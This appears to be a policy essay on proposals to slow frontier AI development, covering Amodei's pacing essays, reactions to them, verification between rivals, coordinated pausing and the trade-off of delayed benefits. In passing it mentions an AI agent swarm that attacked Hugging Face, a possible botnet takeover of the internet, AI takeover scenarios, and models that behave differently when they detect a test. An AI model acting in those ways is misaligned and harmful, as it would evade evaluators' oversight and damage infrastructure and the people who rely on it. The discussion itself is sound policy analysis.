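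Measurements of AI capability are only months old, and several organisations update them regularly. Measurements of protections are less complete, and the Australian figure is two years old. Governments could correct this by publishing every quarter when they expect each major protection to work, alongside their previous estimate. If the expected date slips by three months every quarter, the remaining wait stays the same.

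Several of the capability figures come from the companies themselves. OpenAI wants the law to require developers to track and publish signs that AI is accelerating AI research. This would make it harder for a company to stop publishing when its numbers became embarrassing, but it would not ensure that different companies measured the same thing.

### Calls to slow AI down

Society can also gain time if dangerous capabilities arrive later. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can catch up. One reason Amodei gives is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it helps to build its successors. He also worries, after the attack on Hugging Face, that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause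 hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't learn much about deception or loss of control from models that weak. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Besides embedded evaluators, he wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. He also wants democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Some of this would need government support, because the law makes it difficult for competitors to coordinate.

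Amodei's November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), turns these ideas into principles for legislation. He proposes risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, pacing, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still considers a halt or pause infeasible and undesirable.

In the DNA-screening example, if AI improved at half the expected speed, the virus-making capability would arrive in 18 to 60 months instead of 9 to 30, and the chance of having screening in place first would rise from 57 to about 96 per cent. This assumes legislators would keep working at the same speed, but they might relax if the danger seemed further away. Amodei has little faith in their speed, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

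Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported the September proposal. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model over safety concerns. President Trump rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Beijing dismissed it as a Cold War tactic, and the state newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

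That reaction is unsurprising given Amodei's terms. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants to keep advanced chips from China and stop Chinese companies from copying American models, so that China doesn't overtake the US during a slowdown. These conditions make the plan easier for the US government to accept but harder for China's.

Others think the plan is too weak. According to Zvi, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano fears that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi objects to Anthropic's strategy of leading the industry to raise its safety standards, because staying ahead also pushes rivals to go faster. Cynics suspect marketing because Anthropic was preparing to go public when the first essay appeared.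 A slowdown can protect whichever company is ahead, but the case for one could still be sound.

### Checking that rivals have slowed down

A company or country that slows down needs to know that its rivals have done the same. Embedded evaluators could check this inside American companies, but no such arrangement covers their Chinese competitors. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* notes that Amodei recognises how hard it would be to verify an authoritarian state's compliance. The Toda Peace Institute thinks a coalition of democracies is too narrow for risks of this size. It proposes a United Nations process that would use arms control methods that work between rivals who don't trust each other.

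Inspectors would also need something to measure. Perplexity, the measure OpenAI has suggested, doesn't capture what models gain from later training. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's score changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit on perplexity alone would have restrained almost none of the progress in between.

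An older proposal limits dangerous capabilities instead of speed. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that a developer pause the relevant work when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would learn of the failure and pause similar work, and all of them would resume once they had adequate safeguards. This avoids delaying harmless progress, but it gives companies a reason to test less rigorously, and it works poorly if models behave differently when they detect a test.

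### The cost of delay

Slower progress would also delay the benefits of AI. Amodei believes AI could help cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Whether a slowdown is worth it depends on how much danger it removes. Suppose new medicines would save a million lives a year, and a slowdown would postpone them by one year. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, the slowdown saves more lives than it loses if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than 1 in 8,000. If the catastrophe would kill 10 million people, the slowdown would have to cut the chance by more than 1 in 10. People who expect AI to cause serious but limited disasters can therefore reasonably oppose a slowdown that people who fear extinction consider worthwhile.

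The losses from a slowdown also depend on what slows down. If only the development of new models slowed, hospitals and laboratories could keep adopting existing ones. But some cures may need better models, and so may some defences, such as tools that repair software faster than attackers can exploit it.
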